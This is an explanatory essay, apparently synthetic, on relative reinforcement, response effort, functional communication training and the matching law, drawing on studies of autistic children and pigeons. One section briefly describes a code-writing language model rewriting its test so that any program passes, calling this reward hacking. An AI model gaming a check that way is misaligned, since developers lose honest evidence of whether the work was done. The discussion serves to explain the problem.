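# Relative Reinforcement and Response Effort: When an Alternative Displaces Problem Behavior

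## Problem behavior and its alternative as competing responses

Relative reinforcement is how well one response is rewarded compared with the other available responses. The term comes from behavior analysis, which explains behavior by its consequences. Clinicians use it to understand why a child who knows how to ask for something may go on hitting or biting to get it. They call the hitting or biting problem behavior, and the asking an alternative response. Both can bring the same result, and the child tends to use whichever brings it sooner, more reliably or with less work. Response effort is the physical or procedural work a response requires, and it counts against that response in the comparison.

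Leo, a ten-year-old autistic boy, bit when adults asked him to read from a book, and biting got him out of reading. He spoke in one-word approximations that his teacher could not understand. In *Differential Reinforcement without Extinction*, MacNaul, Cividini-Motta and Randall (2024) taught him to hand over a picture card that read "BREAK". He learned this within four sessions, during which the card worked every time. The researchers then let both responses produce a break. If Leo bit, he got a break at once, with an iPad. If he handed over the card, he waited 35 seconds and got a break without the iPad. The other three children in the study had their requests put at a similar disadvantage, and none of the four kept asking steadily under these conditions.

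MacNaul and colleagues deliberately set conditions that favored problem behavior, and they argue that everyday life probably favors it in much the same way. This is plausible. An adult who has just seen a child bite will usually stop the lesson, whereas an adult who sees a request card can finish the page first, which leaves the child reading for another half minute. A laborious request, such as a full sentence from a child who barely speaks, may take more effort than a bite. And if adults often ignore the request, the child has to repeat it without knowing when it will work, while the bite works every time.

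Functional communication training teaches a request in place of problem behavior. *Functional Communication Training* (Tiger, Hanley and Bruzek, 2008) describes it as one of the most common and effective interventions for severe behavior problems. A treatment manual of the same title (Fisher, Greer and Fuhrman, 2015) advises therapists to choose a request that takes little effort, such as touching a card, and at first to honor it every time. If the child does not ask, the therapist guides the child's hand to the card and immediately gives the break. The manual also warns that prompting a request is itself a demand, so a child who bites to escape demands may bite during the teaching. It adds that parents' presence alone can set off the problem behavior, because they have often spent years giving in to it and have not yet rewarded the new request.

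Reinforcing requests and problem behavior equally may not be enough either, since a child who gets the same result from biting and asking has no obvious reason to stop biting. MacNaul and colleagues cite a 1998 summary of 21 inpatient cases by Louis Hagopian and colleagues. In eleven of these cases, clinicians taught a request while problem behavior still earned the same consequence. Problem behavior did not fall by 90 percent in any of the eleven, and on average it rose by 17.4 percent. A 90 percent reduction is a demanding standard, and these cases were severe enough for hospital treatment, but an average increase is hard to interpret as partial success.

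### The basic terms

A reinforcer is a consequence that makes the response it follows more frequent. If Leo bites more often when breaks follow his bites, the break is a reinforcer for biting, regardless of what the adult intended. Reinforcement is negative when the consequence removes something, as a break removes a lesson, and positive when it adds something, such as a toy.

Extinction means withholding the reinforcer that has maintained a response. For a child who bites to escape reading, it means that the reading continues after the bite. People often confuse extinction with ignoring the child, but an adult who turns away from Leo gives him his break. *Kind Extinction* (Tarbox, Tarbox and colleagues, 2023) tested extinction without ignoring the child. It studied four autistic children aged three and four who had tantrums to get out of instructions and back to their toys. In the first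 phase, both tantrums and requests got them back to their toys, and tantrums held steady or increased, at averages between 0.47 and 1.25 per minute. The clinicians then kept rewarding requests but answered a tantrum with comfort, for example by offering a hand and saying that cleaning up can feel hard, and went on to the next instruction. Tantrums dropped substantially in all four children. The study is small, but its first phase fits the hospital cases, because having a request that worked did not by itself displace the tantrums.

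Concurrent schedules are arrangements in which two or more responses are available at the same time, each with its own rule for reinforcement. Leo's card and bite are an example. Experiments with these schedules led to the matching law, the finding that a response's share of behavior approximates its share of reinforcement.

The rules come in two main kinds. A ratio schedule provides the reinforcer after a number of responses. On a fixed-ratio 1 (FR 1) schedule, the child gets a break for every card, and on FR 5, for every five tasks completed. On a variable-ratio (VR) schedule, the number varies around an average, as when a distracted parent grants about one request in five.

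A variable-interval (VI) schedule reinforces the first response after a waiting time that varies around an average. *Adaptive effort investment in cognitive and physical tasks*, a modeling study, describes the usual laboratory version, in which an animal's first lever press after a randomly chosen interval brings food. A classroom version would be a teacher who is busy for unpredictable stretches and grants the first request made after she is free. A child who asks twice as fast gets roughly twice as many breaks on a ratio schedule, but on a VI schedule faster asking soon stops helping because the waiting times limit how many breaks are available.

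Response effort is separate from the number of responses. Handing over a card from the desk is one response, and so is crossing the room to get the card and handing it over. On FR 1 each earns one break, but the second takes more effort. Authors do not always distinguish the two. *Behavioral Paradigms to Probe Individual Mouse Differences in Value-Based Decision Making*, for instance, treats additional lever presses as effort.

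### Why the request has to match the purpose

In *Reducing behavior problems through functional communication training*, Carr and Durand (1985) based the treatment on the proposal that a tantrum and a spoken request can differ in form but serve the same function, in which case strengthening the request should weaken the tantrum. In their first experiment, children had tantrums, hit others or injured themselves when adults paid them little attention and when tasks were hard. In the second, Carr and Durand used these results to decide whether to teach each of four children with developmental disabilities to ask for attention, for help, or for both. Problem behavior dropped in all four.

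A behavior's form is therefore a poor guide to its treatment. Fisher and colleagues describe a child who hits to get attention, kicks to escape demands and bangs his head for the sensation. He needs three treatments, but would need only one if all three behaviors served to get attention. Similarly, a boy who bites to end a lesson gains little from learning to say "Play with me, please". The phrase may bring him company, but the lesson continues, and biting is still his only way to end it.

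A different reinforcer can sometimes compete with the original one, which is an exception to the rule that the alternative must earn the same thing. The manual suggests a favorite video game for times when a parent is busy with a baby and cannot give the attention that the child's problem behavior usually brings. Slocum and Vollmer (2015) tested a version of this idea with children whose problem behavior got them out of tasks, comparing positive reinforcement for doing as asked with negative reinforcement (a break). Leo's iPad works similarly by adding a second reinforcer to the escape he was already after.

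Some problem behavior produces its own reinforcer, such as head banging that a child does for the sensation. Adults cannot withhold that sensation or provide it in exchange for a card, so Fisher and colleagues consider the training a poor fit for such cases.

### What there is to compare

Two responses that serve the same purpose can still differ in the reinforcement they produce and the effort they require. They are usually compared on five features.

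| Feature | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | How often the response earns its reinforcer | Every request brings a break, or only one in five does |
| Delay | How long the reinforcer takes to arrive | The break comes at once, or after 35 seconds |
| Quality | How much the person prefers this reinforcer to another | A break with an iPad, or a break alone |
| Amount | How much of it there is, or for how long | A toy for 35 seconds, or for 10 |
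| Effort | How much work the response takes | Touching a card, or doing a worksheet |

An adult can change the first four by changing what follows each response. Effort is part of the response itself, so an adult usually has to choose or redesign the request to change it. Richman, Wacker and Winborn did this with a young child, varying how much effort requests took while keeping two responses available.

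A larger reward can offset extra effort. In the mouse study, one lever delivered 15 microliters of liquid and the other delivered less. When the larger reward was three times the smaller, requiring 10 or 15 presses for it instead of two had no significant effect on the mice's choices. When it was only one and a half times the smaller, the mice chose it less and less as the required presses increased. If people behave similarly, an alternative response need not always be as easy as problem behavior, provided that it produces enough additional reinforcement. It is very uncertain whether this holds for a child in the middle of a lesson.

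In *Chaining Differential Reinforcement of Compliance and Functional Communication Training*, Ferris, Howard and colleagues (2025) gave three children the same reinforcement for two alternatives that required different amounts of effort. Each child could get a 20-second break with toys by touching a card in some sessions and by completing one task in others. Both alternatives were reinforced on an FR 1 schedule, and problem behavior was not reinforced in either type of session.

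| Child | Problem behavior per minute before treatment | When the card earned the break | When a task earned the break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allan | 2.59 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Emily | 2.59 | 0.24 | 2.62 |
| Liam | 2.79 | 0.43 | 1.09 |

When Ferris and colleagues let the children choose between the two arrangements, all three picked the card in ten out of ten trials. Effort is probably not the whole explanation. The children wanted to escape the tasks themselves, and a task takes longer than a touch, so the break comes later. Emily and Liam had also used request cards in earlier treatment. For Allan, the low-effort card displaced nearly all of his schoolwork as well as his problem behavior. He did less than 1 percent of what the therapists asked when the card was available, compared with 98 percent when only work earned a break.

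### DRA, with extinction and without it

Differential reinforcement of alternative behavior, or DRA, means reinforcing the alternative response more than problem behavior. For example, Leo gets a break with the iPad when he uses his card, but a break without it when he bites. Functional communication training is DRA in which the alternative response is a request.

For most of its history, textbooks and manuals used the term more strictly, to mean that the alternative is reinforced and problem behavior is not. Autism Speaks' practice guide *Differential Reinforcement of Alternative, Incompatible, or Other Behavior (DRA/I/O)* still lists extinction as a component, but notes that some researchers now replace it with fewer or smaller reinforcers for problem behavior.

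Vollmer, Peters and colleagues (2020), in *On the definition of differential reinforcement of alternative behavior*, proposed dropping the extinction requirement. Under their definition, DRA means giving one type of behavior "greater reinforcement, along at least one dimension" while minimizing reinforcement for another type. They still regard extinction as ideal when it is possible, but they count the procedure as DRA even when it isn't.

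Extinction is often not workable. Older versions had the therapist physically guide the child through the task so that the lesson continued even after the child bit someone. Tarbox and colleagues call this difficult with a large or strong child and ethically troubling. Withholding the reinforcer can also make the behavior get worse before it fades. MacNaul and colleagues note that some autistic people who have been through extinction have criticized it. A parent who cannot keep withholding the reinforcer during head banging, and should not try to, can still make sure that asking brings better reinforcement.

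The new definition had experimental support. In *An investigation of differential reinforcement of alternative behavior without extinction*, Athens and Vollmer (2010) worked with seven children whose problem behavior still produced reinforcers throughout the study. They made the reinforcer for appropriate behavior last longer, come sooner or be of higher quality. Behavior improved most, and most consistently, when they combined several of these advantages.

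Still, a procedure can meet the definition and fail. For example, using a card might earn a longer break than biting does, but five minutes later, so the reinforcement is better in duration and much worse in delay. The definition also leaves out effort, because effort is a property of the response and not of what the response earns. Whether the alternative displaces problem behavior depends on the effort each response takes and on all the dimensions of the reinforcement it earns, which a clinician has to measure.

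### A model that can rewrite its test

Language models that write code can face a similar choice. Developers often train such a model by running an automatic test on its program and rewarding the model when the program passes, which makes the rewarded kinds of output more likely. A model asked to repair a faulty program can repair it, which is honest completion. If it can also edit the test, it can rewrite the test so that any program passes, which is reward hacking. Both responses earn the same proxy reward, the score used in training, but only the repair earns the true reward, a working program. Honest completion resembles Allan's worksheet more than his card, because it is the laborious response and developers cannot replace it with an easier one without giving up the work they wanted.

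A reinforcer is any consequence that makes a response more frequent. The definition doesn't require a child, distress or a wish to escape, so the same questions arise for Leo and for the model. When an acceptable response and an unacceptable one can both produce the reinforcer, how much better or sooner must the reinforcement for the acceptable response be, or how much less effort must that response take, before it displaces the other? Can it do so while the unacceptable response is still reinforced?

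## Predicting how behavior divides: the matching law

How much better the reinforcement for an alternative must be can partly be calculated, and the calculation originated in an experiment with pigeons. In *Relative and Absolute Strength of Response as a Function of Frequency of Reinforcement*, Herrnstein (1961) gave each of three hungry pigeons two keys to peck, a red one on the left and a white one on the right. Each key had its own variable-interval (VI) schedule, on which some pecks produced four seconds' access to grain.

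Herrnstein varied the average wait on each key while keeping the total at about 40 reinforcers an hour. In one condition both waits averaged three minutes, so each key supplied half the food. In another they averaged 1.8 and 9 minutes, so one key supplied about 83 percent of it. The birds worked under each pair of schedules for 16 to 45 sessions of roughly an hour and a half, and Herrnstein counted the pecks in the last five. The share of pecks that a key received came close to the share of food it supplied, with a largest discrepancy of about 8 percent. This is the matching law:

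B1/(B1 + B2) = R1/(R1 + R2)

B1 and B2 are the numbers of each response, and R1 and R2 are the reinforcers that each response actually earned.

The result depended on a changeover delay, a 1.5-second period after each switch between keys when no peck could produce food. When two of the birds worked without the delay, they gave only 50 and 56 percent of their pecks to a key that supplied about 66 percent of the food. Herrnstein's explanation was that food sometimes arrived just after a switch and reinforced switching, so the birds divided their pecks more evenly. Similarly, if Leo bites in class and then hands over his card, the break his teacher gives him for the card could also reinforce the bite that came before it.

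### Sensitivity and bias

Later experiments departed from strict matching in regular ways. Baum (1974), in *On two types of deviation from the matching law*, described them with a more general equation:

B1/B2 = b (R1/R2)^a

The exponent a is sensitivity, or how strongly choice follows the reinforcement ratio. If a is 1, doubling the reinforcement ratio doubles the response ratio. If a is 0.8, doubling it multiplies the response ratio by only about 1.7, which researchers call undermatching. If a is above 1, the response ratio is more extreme than the reinforcement ratio, which is called overmatching. The multiplier b is bias, a constant preference that remains when both responses are reinforced equally. If b is 2, the person then makes the first response twice as often as the second. When a and b are both 1, the equation reduces to Herrnstein's.

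Researchers estimate the two numbers by measuring choice at several reinforcement ratios and plotting the logarithms, which turns the equation into a straight line. The slope of the line is a, and its height where reinforcement is equal is the logarithm of b.

Undermatching is common. *Within-Session Matching Analyses to Quantify the Effects of Individualized Preferred Interactions* gives about 0.8 as the typical sensitivity in animal experiments. Baum called its causes obscure but noted some evidence that animals match better when they can easily tell the alternatives apart. *Entropy-based metrics for predicting choice behavior based on local response to reward*, a study of mice and monkeys, adds that undermatching may also occur because the animal credits a reward to the wrong choice or chooses erratically.

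Anything other than reinforcement rate that makes one response preferable can cause bias. Reed and Kaplan (2011), in *Matching Law Tutorial for Practitioners*, describe a 1992 experiment by Nancy Neef and colleagues in which students chose between two stacks of math problems. When one stack earned nickels and the other classroom program money, all three students did more problems from the nickel stack than the reinforcement rates predicted. Effort can also bias choice. In a 2008 experiment, Reed and Brian Martens made one stack harder by using problems that students could solve accurately but not fluently, and the students' choices became substantially biased toward the easy stack. Reed and Kaplan conclude that students in this position will prefer the easier work even when the harder work earns more reinforcement, which they find worrying for schools.

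Where an experimenter can measure a difference in amount or delay, it makes more sense to put it into the equation than to leave it in the bias. In 1969 William Baum and Howard Rachlin proposed multiplying the ratios:

B1/B2 = (R1/R2) × (A1/A2) × (I1/I2)

A is the amount of each reinforcer and I is its immediacy, which is 1 divided by the delay. (Baum and Rachlin measured behavior as time spent on each option, but the same form works for response counts.) If one response is reinforced twice as often as another, with reinforcers three times as large and half the delay, it should occur 12 times as often. Poling, Edwards and colleagues (2011), in *The Matching Law*, give a later version in which each ratio has its own sensitivity, so delay can matter a great deal to someone for whom amount matters little. They add that experiments on amount and delay have given rather inconsistent results.

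The immediacy term also fails when a reinforcer is immediate. Leo got a break immediately when he bit and after 35 seconds when he used his card, so the ratio of immediacies is infinite, and the equation predicts that he would never use the card. Later researchers avoided this problem with hyperbolic discounting, a curve that gives an immediate reinforcer a finite value.

### A worked example

Suppose that problem behavior produces 20 reinforcers an hour and the alternative produces 40. Strict matching predicts that problem behavior will make up 20/(20 + 40), or 33 percent, of responses. With a sensitivity of 0.8, the ratio of problem behavior to the alternative is (20/40)^0.8, or about 0.57 to 1, which is 36 percent. If problem behavior is also easier, and this produces a bias of 2 toward it, the ratio doubles to about 1.15 to 1. Problem behavior then makes up 53 percent of responses, although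 the alternative is reinforced twice as often.

The last column of the table shows how many reinforcers an hour the alternative would have to produce to hold problem behavior to 10 percent if problem behavior still produced 20 an hour.

| Assumptions | Problem behavior's share when the alternative earns 40 an hour | Reinforcers an hour the alternative needs to hold it to 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
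| Strict matching | 33% | 180 |
| Sensitivity of 0.8 | 36% | About 310 |
| Sensitivity of 0.8 and a bias of 2 toward problem behavior | 53% | About 740 |

No adult could deliver 740 reinforcers an hour, or one every five seconds. If each reinforcer is a 30-second break, an hour has room for 120 at most. Reinforcing problem behavior less often is far more practical, because only the ratio matters. If the alternative still earned 40 reinforcers an hour and problem behavior earned about one, problem behavior would drop to 10 percent.

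An adult who can't reduce reinforcement for problem behavior that far has other options. An easier request that removed the bias would lower the 740 to about 310. Alternatively, the adult could keep the request's twofold advantage in rate and also make its breaks a little over four times as long and deliver them a little over four times as soon as those for problem behavior. This last figure assumes that the child's sensitivity to amount and delay is also 0.8, which may well be wrong for any particular child.

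None of these changes brings problem behavior to zero. On interval schedules, better reinforcement for the alternative reduces problem behavior, but the equation still predicts some of it as long as it produces any reinforcement. *Matching Behavior as a Tradeoff Between Reward Maximization and Demands on Neural Computation* points out that trying even a much poorer option now and then is sensible on a VI schedule, because a reinforcer stays available until the response occurs. For example, a parent who has held out all afternoon may be quite likely to give in to the next tantrum.

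Both responses also compete with everything else the person could be doing. In 1970 Herrnstein wrote an equation for a single response:

B1 = k R1/(R1 + Re)

Here k is the highest possible rate of the response, and Re is the reinforcement from all other sources. In the strict version of the example, suppose that toys and company provide another 60 reinforcers an hour. Problem behavior then falls from 33 percent of everything the child does to 20/120, or 17 percent, even though no one has improved the request. But requests also fall by half, because the toys and company compete with them just as much.

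### Why ratio schedules push choice to one side

On a ratio schedule, reinforcers don't accumulate for one response while the person is making another. If one response is reinforced every fifth time on average and another every tenth time, a hundred of the first produce about 20 reinforcers and a hundred of the second produce about 10. Every response the person moves to the poorer option therefore reduces the total number of reinforcers they can expect.

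Strict matching leads to the same conclusion. If the person divides 200 responses equally, the first option provides two thirds of the reinforcers but receives only half of the responses, so the shares do not match. Moving responses to the first option raises both shares, and they become equal only when all the responses have moved.

When the two ratios are equal, as when a child gets a break for every bite and every request, every possible split satisfies the law, so it doesn't predict which one will occur. The outcome then depends on effort, delay, quality and amount, and even a modest difference in one of these could decide it. That would help explain why children in the previous section kept having tantrums when requests worked equally well.

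Undermatching makes the all-or-nothing result only slightly less extreme. With a sensitivity of 0.8 and no bias, the generalized equation gives 94 percent of responses to an option that is reinforced twice as often per response. Bias has a much larger effect than it does on interval schedules. With the bias of 2 from the worked example, problem behavior would still make up 67 percent of responses even if the alternative were reinforced twice as often per response.

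If problem behavior were reinforced every fourth time and the alternative every time, problem behavior would fall to about 11 percent. On interval schedules, a reduction of that size required more than 30 times as much reinforcement for the alternative. A fourfold difference is enough on ratio schedules because each shift toward the alternative increases its reinforcement and reduces reinforcement for problem behavior, which produces a further shift. These figures go beyond the equation's best evidence, though, which comes mainly from pairs of VI schedules. Poling and colleagues caution that matching may or may not occur on other pairs.

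### Putting the alternative on an interval schedule

Adults often have little control over the reinforcement schedule for problem behavior, but they can choose the schedule for the alternative. In *Practical implications of the matching law*, Myerson and Hale (1984) argued that the alternative should be reinforced on a variable-interval (VI) schedule, whatever kind of schedule maintains the problem behavior.

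The advantage is easiest to see when problem behavior is on a ratio schedule. Suppose that every fifth problem response is reinforced. If adults honor every sixth request, problem behavior has the better ratio, and strict matching predicts that requests will disappear. If they honor every fourth request instead, it predicts that problem behavior will disappear. Adults who misjudge the ratio slightly could therefore lose the alternative and have no requests left to reinforce.

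A VI schedule avoids this sudden drop. If adults honor the first request after a wait that averages 90 seconds, about 40 reinforcers become available each hour, and each stays available until the child asks. Under strict matching, requests and problem behavior must earn the same number of reinforcers per response, here one for every five. The child should therefore make about 200 requests and 100 problem responses an hour. Shortening the average wait to a minute would, in theory, displace problem behavior entirely, because on a ratio schedule no reinforcers build up for problem behavior while the child is making requests.

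According to Myerson and Hale, variable-interval (VI) schedules remain superior even when choice is highly biased or shows pronounced undermatching. In the same example, with a bias of 2 toward problem behavior, the 90-second schedule would still maintain about 100 requests an hour. On a ratio schedule, adults would have to honor more than two requests in five to maintain any.

This is useful advice for a teacher who can't answer every request. It is less convincing for the start of treatment, when therapists honor every request so that the child learns what requesting does. If adults can keep that up, the alternative already has the best possible ratio of reinforcers to responses, and it will fail only if problem behavior is reinforced nearly as reliably or is much easier. The equation also leaves out how the child reacts to refusals under the VI schedule. In the example, adults turn down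 160 of the child's 200 requests each hour, which may upset the child and make biting more likely.

### Melioration and maximizing

The matching law describes how behavior eventually divides among responses, but it does not explain what produces that division. In 1980 Herrnstein and William Vaughan proposed a process called melioration, in which behavior shifts toward whichever response currently earns more reinforcement for the time spent on it.

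The worked example can also be measured in time instead of responses. If the child spends half an hour on each response, problem behavior earns 20 reinforcers in its half hour, a local rate of 40 an hour. The alternative earns 40 in its half hour, a local rate of 80 an hour, so the child shifts time toward it. The shifting stops when problem behavior takes up 20 minutes and the alternative 40, because both local rates are then 60 an hour. The child now spends a third of the time on problem behavior, matching the third of the reinforcers it earns.

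A rival account is that animals maximize, dividing their behavior in whatever way produces the most reinforcement overall. Ordinary pairs of VI schedules can't distinguish the two accounts because, as *The active time model of concurrent choice* notes, matching also produces the highest overall rate of reinforcement on those schedules. A useful test needs an arrangement in which the response that produces more reinforcement at the moment leads to less in the long run.

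*Matching, Maximizing, and the Hyperbolic Reinforcement Feedback Function* (Prelec, 1982) gives an example in which a person repeatedly chooses between two options. Option A gives a reward with a probability of 0.03 each time it is chosen, much like a variable-ratio (VR) schedule. Option B resembles a variable-interval (VI) schedule. On every trial, there is a 0.02 chance that a reward becomes available at B, and it stays available until the person next chooses B. The longer the person goes without choosing B, the more likely the next choice of B is to be rewarded.

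| Rule | Pattern of choices | Rewards per 100 choices |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize the overall rate | A twelve times, then B once | 4.55 |
| Take whichever option is likelier to pay now | A and B in turn | 3.48 |
| Match | B often enough that it pays no more per choice than A | 3.00 |

Prelec compares B to an exotic restaurant dish that people fully enjoy only if they eat it rarely. Someone who follows the matching law orders it so often that it becomes no better than the ordinary dish. In *Utility Maximization and Melioration*, Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues (1993) use the term "internalities" for such effects, in which a choice changes the value of the same person's later choices.

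Prelec concluded that the evidence from animal experiments strongly favored matching over maximizing, but part of that evidence is weaker than it looks. Ziriax (1984), in *Concurrent variable-interval variable-ratio schedules can provide only weak evidence for matching*, used computer simulations and pigeons to show that matching can be an artifact when a VI schedule is paired with a VR schedule. Responding more on a ratio schedule produces more reinforcement, so the reinforcement ratio partly follows the bird's choices, and a close match between the two does not show which caused the other.

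Vaughan (1981), in *Melioration, Matching, and Maximization*, tested melioration against maximizing more directly. Three pigeons chose between two keys, and each bird's choices during one period determined the reinforcement rates on both keys in the next. In the first condition, both theories predicted that the birds would spend between 12.5 and 25 percent of their time on the right key, and they did. In the second, melioration predicted that they would shift to between 75 and 87.5 percent, even though this would substantially reduce their food. All three eventually did. Bland and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2018, and most of their pigeons also followed the local changes in reinforcement.

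At least one other rule besides melioration produces this result. A later experiment compared the four-minute periods of Vaughan's method with six-second ones. A simulation that always chose the key more likely to produce a reinforcer at that moment made choices like the pigeons' at both lengths. In another experiment, animals earned reinforcers only when their choices departed from matching by a set amount. Once a light signaled whether they had departed far enough, researchers could train them to depart from matching with no apparent limit. The overall rate of reinforcement predicted their choices, while relative reinforcement did not.

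There is fairly good evidence that animals can give up long-run reinforcement when nothing signals the loss, but much weaker evidence that melioration is the exact mechanism. Herrnstein nevertheless extended the argument to people in *Rational Choice Theory* (1990). He proposed that both people and animals settle on a division of behavior that makes the average returns from their options equal, even when another division would earn more.

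If he was right, a child's problem behavior could persist even as it made the child's life worse. Frequent hitting may gradually make adults less willing to offer anything, so the child gets less overall. But if each hit still works faster than each request, hitting is the better option at the moment of choosing. Promising the child a better week would then probably do less than improving what the child gets for the next request.

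### How far to trust the equation

Much of this evidence comes from pigeons, and people's choices follow the matching law less closely. In 1993, Pauline Horne and Fergus Lowe reported a series of experiments in which people worked on concurrent VI schedules. Participants' choices often departed from matching and tended to agree with the rules they gave for their own behavior. Someone who decides early that the left button is better may rarely press the right one again, and so may never learn that it delivers more reinforcers.

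One reply is to limit the law's scope. Poling and colleagues say that research has shown matching only for behavior that consequences shape directly, and that the basic research did not study behavior controlled by verbal rules. This limit excludes much of what adults do, since they follow rules much of the time, but less of what a child like Leo does, since he has few words and probably isn't following a verbal rule about when his teacher provides reinforcement.

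A second reply is that people in laboratories may not have had enough chance to learn the difference between the schedules. Baum's suggestion that matching improves when the alternatives are easy to tell apart supports this, as does the fact that Herrnstein's pigeons had dozens of sessions. But the reply is less persuasive because it also makes the law harder to refute, since almost any failure of matching could be attributed to poor discrimination.

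People's behavior sometimes follows the matching law outside the laboratory. Poling and colleagues cite studies in which the generalized equation describes how basketball players divide their shots between two-pointers and three-pointers, and how professional football teams divide their plays between runs and passes. These results show that verbal adults can match, though Poling and colleagues doubt that anyone could use the findings to improve a team's scoring. Researchers have also fitted the equation to children's problem behavior.

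A different objection is that the generalized equation fits so well because it is flexible. Researchers choose a and b separately for each individual after seeing the data. With only two conditions, the fit is perfect no matter what the person did, because a straight line passes through any two points. Researchers also can't tell from a bias of 2 alone whether it reflects effort, a better reinforcer, or a favorite side of the table.

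Sensitivity is similarly ambiguous. *Deviation from the matching law reflects an optimal strategy involving learning over multiple timescales* examines monkeys whose reward rates changed unpredictably, typically after 100 to 200 trials, and argues that their departures from matching were a good way to cope with the changes. A low value of a may therefore reflect an unstable environment rather than a general indifference to reinforcement.

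In Baum's equation, bias multiplies the response ratio by the same amount at every reinforcement ratio. Baum reported that data from a variety of experiments generally fit this pattern. A bias that grew or reversed as the reinforcement ratio changed would be evidence against the equation, but researchers would have to test enough ratios to detect it.

Poling and colleagues still accept much of the objection. They call the generalized equation a reasonable description after the fact, but say it predicts an individual's behavior only when there are enough earlier data to estimate a and b and conditions have stayed the same. The 53 percent in the worked example is a prediction about an imaginary child with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a bias of 2. For a real child, a clinician would have to estimate both numbers under some conditions and then test whether they predict the child's behavior under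 a new one.

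## Measuring what each response now earns

To apply the matching law to a child, a clinician needs to know how much reinforcement the problem behavior and the alternative each earn now. Asking the adults is unreliable. A father who scolds his child for hitting may believe he ignores it, because he doesn't think of scolding as attention. Clinicians therefore find out which reinforcer maintains the problem behavior, record both responses and every delivery of that reinforcer, and compare each response's share of behavior with its share of reinforcement.

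### Finding the reinforcer

The usual method is a functional analysis, a set of short test sessions that differ in what follows problem behavior, such as hitting. In some sessions an adult gives the child attention after each hit, in others the adult stops a task, and in others the adult hands back a toy. In comparison sessions, the child has free access to attention and toys, no one asks for any work, and hitting changes nothing. If the child hits often only when hitting brings attention, attention is the reinforcer.

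Watching a child in ordinary life can suggest what reinforces a behavior but can't establish it. When Leo bites, his teacher probably speaks to him as well as stopping the lesson, so attention follows his bites about as regularly as breaks do. An observer who recorded only attention could easily conclude that he bites to get attention.

*Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* points out that a reinforcer must also be more probable after the response than at other times. If it is equally probable at other times, the behavior may decline even though the consequence often follows it closely. A teacher who chats with a child all day will often be chatting just after he hits her, but he doesn't need to hit her to get the conversation.

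### An invented observation record

Suppose a functional analysis has shown that Maya, a six-year-old, hits her father to get his attention. She can also get it by tapping his arm. The table is an invented record of ten minutes at home.

| Time | What Maya does | What her father does |
|---|---|---|
| 0:50 | Taps | Nothing |
| 1:10 | Hits | Scolds her from 1:13, for 20 seconds |
| 2:40 | Hits | Nothing |
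| 3:05 | Taps | Answers at 3:13, for 5 seconds |
| 4:20 | Hits | Talks to her from 4:22, for 25 seconds |
| 5:30 | Plays | Remarks on her game, for 5 seconds |
| 6:30 | Hits | Nothing |
| 6:45 | Hits | Scolds her from 6:47, for 20 seconds |
| 8:00 | Taps | Answers at 8:20, for 10 seconds |
| 9:00 | Hits | Scolds her from 9:02, for 15 seconds |
| 9:40 | Taps | Answers at 9:44, for 5 seconds |

The observer needs a rule for deciding which response earned each delivery of attention. One possible rule is to credit attention to Maya's most recent response if the attention begins within 10 seconds of that response. Extending the limit to 30 seconds changes the result only for the tap at 8:00.

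| Measure | Hitting | Tapping | Hitting's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 6 | 4 | 60% |
| Deliveries of attention, 10-second rule | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| Deliveries of attention, 30-second rule | 4 | 3 | 57% |
| Seconds of attention, 10-second rule | 80 | 10 | 89% |
| Seconds of attention, 30-second rule | 80 | 20 | 80% |

Maya's behavior comes close to matching under either rule when reinforcement is measured by number of deliveries, but not when it is measured by seconds of attention. The rule also determines which response appears to work more often. Hitting works 67 percent of the time (four times out of six), while tapping works 50 percent of the time under the 10-second rule and 75 percent under the 30-second rule. A successful hit brings 20 seconds of attention on average, after a wait of about two seconds, and no tap brings more than 10 seconds. A clinician who used the 30-second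 rule might still decide from the success rates that tapping already brings better reinforcement.

The record also allows a rough check of whether attention depends on hitting. Attention began within 10 seconds after four of the six hits, but in only about 7 percent of the 54 ten-second periods that made up the rest of the session. Maya's father is therefore far more likely to start talking to her just after a hit than at other times.

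His remark at 5:30 follows neither response, so it belongs in neither column. The observer should still write it down, because behavior also depends on reinforcement that arrives whatever the person does, as McDowell explains in *Matching theory in natural human environments* (1988).

Ten minutes of observation gives only one pair of shares, which is too little to estimate sensitivity and bias. In Reed and Kaplan's example, a hypothetical client uses aggression and requests to get attention. The fitted line has a slope of 0.87, so doubling the reinforcement ratio for aggression multiplies its response ratio by about 1.8. The line's height is −0.009 where reinforcement is equal, which corresponds to a bias of 0.98, close enough to 1 to ignore.

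Researchers usually also report the variance accounted for, which describes how closely the points follow the fitted line. At 100 percent, every point falls on the line. A high figure doesn't mean the person matched strictly, since points can lie close to a line with a slope of only 0.3.

### People with their own caregivers

Borrero and Vollmer (2002), in *An application of the matching law to severe problem behavior*, followed this procedure with four people with developmental disabilities. They observed three participants with their caregivers in a clinical laboratory and one at home, recording problem behavior, appropriate behavior and events that might reinforce either. They then used functional analyses to identify each person's reinforcers and computed the shares from the observation records. For all four people, the relative rate of problem behavior approximately matched the relative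 rate of reinforcement for it.

The functional analyses make this stronger evidence than a record of attention alone, and the study also covered reinforcers other than attention. But the researchers did not change what the caregivers did, so the match could have more than one explanation. Borrero and Vollmer warned of practical and conceptual limits to using the matching law this way.

One practical problem is deciding what to measure. In *Characterizing Response-Reinforcer Relations in the Natural Environment*, Sy, Borrero and Borrero (2010) compared several measures of one person's behavior. They asked whether the behavior followed how often each response earned the reinforcer or how long the reinforcer lasted. They also varied how close in time a response and a consequence had to be to count as linked, and how they divided up the observations. They then tested whether behavior would appear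 to match an event they had not shown to reinforce the problem behavior. They concluded that duration may be an important part of reinforcement and that the time frame matters. With only one participant, the study can't establish which measure clinicians should use, but it suggests trying more than one, as in Maya's record.

Borrero and Vollmer linked consequences to the responses that occurred close to them in time. In a 2005 study of three students aged 14 to 19, Claire St. Peter and colleagues instead divided their observations into blocks of time and counted the responses and the adult attention in each.

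In the undergraduate thesis *Methods for Aggregating Descriptive Assessment Data Prior to Conducting a Matching Analysis*, Robinson (2013) tested how long the blocks should be, using data from two four-year-old boys whose teacher thought they disrupted preschool activities to get attention. An experimenter gave them attention on planned schedules, both when they were working and when they were not. Robinson then analyzed the sessions in blocks of one, two and a half, and five minutes, and compared each analysis with one based on averages for whole conditions. The two-and-a-half-minute blocks came closest to the analysis based on averages. The boys' ordinary classroom records were more variable than the experimental ones.

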